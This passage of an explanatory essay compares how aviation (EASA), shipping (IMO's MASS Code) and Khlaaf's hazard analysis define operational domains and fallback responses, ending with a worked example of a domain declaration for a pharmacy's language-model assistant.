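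Fallback also gets less attention than it would in a driverless car, partly because a person is still in charge. EASA's levels differ from SAE International's levels for cars. At EASA's Level 1, the AI supports a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person can always override it. It has full authority only at Level 3, with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved. The 2024 paper covers Levels 1 and 2, where a pilot or controller can take over. At the upper end of Level 3, the developer would have to specify a complete fault response, as for the taxi.

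EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules, but the rules were still proposals in September 2026, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). On 10 November 2025, it published a first set of detailed specifications for comment, in response to the EU's AI Act. These specifications cover the operational domain, according to a flight school's head of training in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

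EASA (2026) proposed a third edition of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The related industry standard is AS 6983, a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. It was a draft in February 2023, when Kaakai and colleagues described their approach as one of its cornerstones.

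### The operational envelope of a ship

Shipping also uses two levels but divides them differently. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO), requires an "operational envelope" for the whole ship and an ODD for each autonomous or remotely operated system on it.

IMO adopted the code at a committee session from 13 to 22 May 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary. IMO will first gather experience with it, and Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version to be in force on 1 January 2032 (*MSC 111 summary report*, 2026).

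The code defines an ODD in the broad sense, including internal events such as component failure as well as external factors such as geography and weather. Each system should be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD. The ship's envelope covers the area of operation, traffic, communications coverage, environmental limits, modes of operation, and the division of tasks between people and software. It also has to include all reasonably foreseeable degraded states.

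Because there are two levels, one system can leave its ODD while the ship continues to operate. These invented events show how the code's terms relate to each other on an unmanned coastal cargo ship that uses cameras and radar to detect other vessels.

| Event | Status under the code | What the ship does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog takes the cameras outside their ODD | Degraded state, still inside the envelope | Slows down and relies on its radar |
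| The radar fails too | Outside the envelope, so it enters a fallback state | Anchors and warns nearby vessels |
| The anchor drags towards the shore | Beyond the fallback state | Follows a contingency plan, such as calling a tug |

Under the code, a ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state". The taxi is in a similar position between losing a sensor on the main road and reaching a lay-by, but road standards have no common name for that interval.

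Unlike a parked taxi, a ship drifts when it stops its engines. A ship 5 nautical miles from the coast and drifting towards it at 2 knots runs aground in two and a half hours, so stopping isn't a safe fallback if the nearest tug is three hours away. The code therefore defines a fallback response as the actions needed to enter the fallback state, stay in it safely and eventually recover. Car makers could usefully copy this definition. The driverless taxis that ran out of power after the San Francisco fireworks came to a stop but could not recover by themselves.

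Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may also need more than one independent fallback state at any time. Anchoring and holding position with the engines are not independent if the anchor release and the engine controls share an electrical switchboard. Designers who follow the code consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which should expose this kind of weakness.

The code uses "fallback" inconsistently. In the chapter on operations, a ship that keeps operating inside its envelope with reduced capability is in a degraded state, and it enters a fallback state only when it can't stay inside. In the chapter on system design, "fallback state" means continued operation at reduced performance. A designer who followed the system design chapter might treat slowing down in fog as a fallback and never plan for the loss of the radar. The definition in the operations chapter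 is clearer and more useful.

A human master is always responsible for the ship, and the crew or remote operators should always be able to take over. Nobody can do so if the ship has no one aboard and its link to shore fails. The code deals with lost connections through fallback states, so such a state has to be safe for as long as nobody can take control.

The code's chapter on navigation requires the system to monitor its surroundings, predict what will happen and avoid collisions in accordance with the international collision regulations. An avoiding action must not create another situation with an intolerable risk. But the code doesn't list objects and events, apart from limits on traffic. It suggests, for example, that the envelope might limit the number of ships within six nautical miles. A developer would still have to list objects such as kayaks, drifting containers and fishing nets,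 and specify a response to each.

The approval paperwork for ships is better than most road equivalents. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate has spaces for its limitations, the conditions for entering each fallback state and the contingency plans, so an inspector can compare these with the ship's behaviour. Approval can also depend on the staff ashore. If an operations centre is approved to control one ship and the company adds a second, the authority may need to review the original assumptions. A similar rule for driverless taxis would have raised the question of whether Waymo's remote staff could handle a citywide power cut.

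### A domain for general-purpose AI

An aircraft component or a ship has a known job, but a company can use the same language model to draft contracts, answer patients' questions or write software. In the 2023 paper where she criticised failure mode analysis for AI, Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess such a model's safety until someone specifies where it will be used. Each application brings its own risks, and there are too many applications to assess them all.

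Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. The comparison is sound, but a general-purpose model is more like an aircraft engine. Authorities certify an engine separately, with declared operating limits, and the aircraft that carries it still needs its own approval. A general-purpose model could be treated the same way if its developer declared limits for it, which is close to EASA's division between the system and the component.

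General tests have some value even when a model has no declared use. For example, a tester can measure how often the model invents a legal precedent. But an invented precedent does little harm in a novel and a great deal in a court filing, so the tester needs to know the use to estimate risk from the error rate. Khlaaf also suggests that much of what AI developers call "red teaming", which means probing a model for harmful outputs, is boundary testing. Boundary testing is difficult to do well when the boundary hasn't been defined.

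A model that does what its developers intended can still cause harm. Khlaaf therefore objects to equating value alignment, the effort to make AI pursue human values, with safety. In engineering terms, alignment is a requirement that the system should meet. Safety engineers also have to ask what harm the system could cause even when it meets it.

### From five categories to a table of hazards

Khlaaf bases the proposed ODD on Thorn and colleagues' taxonomy but replaces roads and weather with five categories. The last column shows the entries for Khlaaf's example, an image classifier for skin cancer.

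| Category | What it covers | Entries | Skin cancer example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The field of use, such as law or finance | 17 | Human health |
| Users | People who build, use or supervise the system, supply its data or are its subjects | 8 | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | 6 | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Attributes such as age, disability and language | 19 | Race |
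| Assets | What an organisation needs to protect, such as data or money | 7 | Data |

Several entries have subdivisions. Under "users", for instance, Khlaaf lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", including a "warm body". Khlaaf separates these roles because developers often say a person will supervise the system without specifying what that person should do.

The assessors choose an application and then go through the other categories, looking for hazards that arise from their interaction. Choosing one main entry from each category gives 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations. Fixing the application reduces this to 6,384, which is still a lot but far more manageable, especially as the assessors will find no hazard in many of them.

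Each hazard gets a row in a table. In the skin cancer example, the hazard is that the training data don't properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is using the classifier on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. The assessors score the severity and likelihood, list measures to reduce the risk, and then score the risk again. They repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

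Khlaaf scores the example 2B, meaning "critical" severity, the second-highest class, and "probable" likelihood. The severity is debatable, since a missed skin cancer can kill and the scale puts death in the highest class. The likelihood is a bigger problem because Khlaaf leaves the method for estimating it to future research, so two careful teams could give the same hazard different scores. The table is more dependable for finding hazards than for ranking them.

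The categories, such as protected characteristics and assets, also mostly describe who or what could suffer harm, whereas the attributes of a road ODD, such as rain and speed, describe the conditions in which a taxi may drive. The taxi company can exclude snow without treating anyone unfairly. A clinic could declare that its classifier works only on light skin, which would be honest about the system's limits but would deny some patients the service. It would be better to collect more images and test each group separately.

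### The missing three parts

Khlaaf cites the report by Thorn and colleagues but extends only its environment taxonomy. The report's other three parts, which cover event responses, system behaviour and fault management, have no counterpart among the five categories.

| Part | Kaakai and colleagues | IMO | Khlaaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating environment | Environmental parameters | Geographical and environmental limits | Application and users |
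| Object and event detection and response | No separate group | Navigation chapter, without a list of events | None |
| System behaviour | Speed, altitude and angles, but no manoeuvres | Modes of operation | None |
| Fault management | Health parameters, with responses as design options | Degraded states, fallback states and contingency plans | None, though hazards can include faults |

The column for risk-reducing measures in Khlaaf's table could hold some of the missing material, but nothing prompts the assessors to look for it. If a pharmacy chain used a general-purpose language model to answer customers' questions, a four-part declaration might begin like this.

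| Part | Pharmacy assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Operating environment | Adults asking in English about 300 non-prescription products |
| Object and event detection and response | If a customer mentions pregnancy, pass the chat to a pharmacist; if a customer describes an overdose, give the emergency number at once |
| System behaviour | Answers questions and looks up product leaflets; never places an order or makes a diagnosis |
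| Fault management | If the leaflet database is offline, answer no questions about doses; if no pharmacist replies within two minutes, give the customer a telephone number |

Using Khlaaf's categories, the assessors would probably identify the risk for pregnant customers, since pregnancy is one of the protected characteristics. They would be less likely to identify the two-minute limit, which matters because many customers may need a pharmacist at the same time during a flu outbreak.

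An ODD exit is also harder to detect in a conversation than on a road. Rain takes minutes to build up, and the taxi company can measure it with a gauge. A customer can leave the pharmacy's domain in one sentence by asking about a child's prescription, and the assistant can recognise this only by interpreting the text. If the same model answers the question and decides whether it is permitted, one misunderstanding can make both the answer and the decision wrong.

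### Models sold for open-ended use

Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model can have many uses, but that each intended use needs its own risk assessment. Even when the same risk appears in several uses, its causes and consequences may differ. This responds to the objection that developers sell these models because customers can use them for almost anything, so a list of permitted conditions would seem to remove their appeal.

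Safety regulators already expect similar specifications. Under IMO's code, software on autonomous ships should have an "explicit and well-defined" ODD. A shipowner who wanted a language model to interpret radio messages would therefore have to declare an ODD for that task. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants to specify a system's domain boundaries and prohibited uses.

Khlaaf's answer works fairly well for the pharmacy, which knows its customers and products and can test the assistant on both. But the pharmacy probably can't inspect the model's training data, so it has to find gaps by testing. The developer could inspect the data but doesn't know about the pharmacy, so each has only part of the information that EASA would want in one file. An update to the model could also suddenly change the assistant's answers, so the pharmacy needs notice of updates and time to repeat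 its tests.

Assessing one use at a time works much less well for a chat assistant offered directly to the public, because its intended use is almost anything a person might type and assessors would never finish. The developer can still declare exclusions, such as medical emergencies or help with making weapons, and specify how the assistant should respond when a user raises them. But a person who wants to misuse the model will ignore its declared purpose, so to assess harms from misuse, assessors have to find out what the model can do for a determined user.
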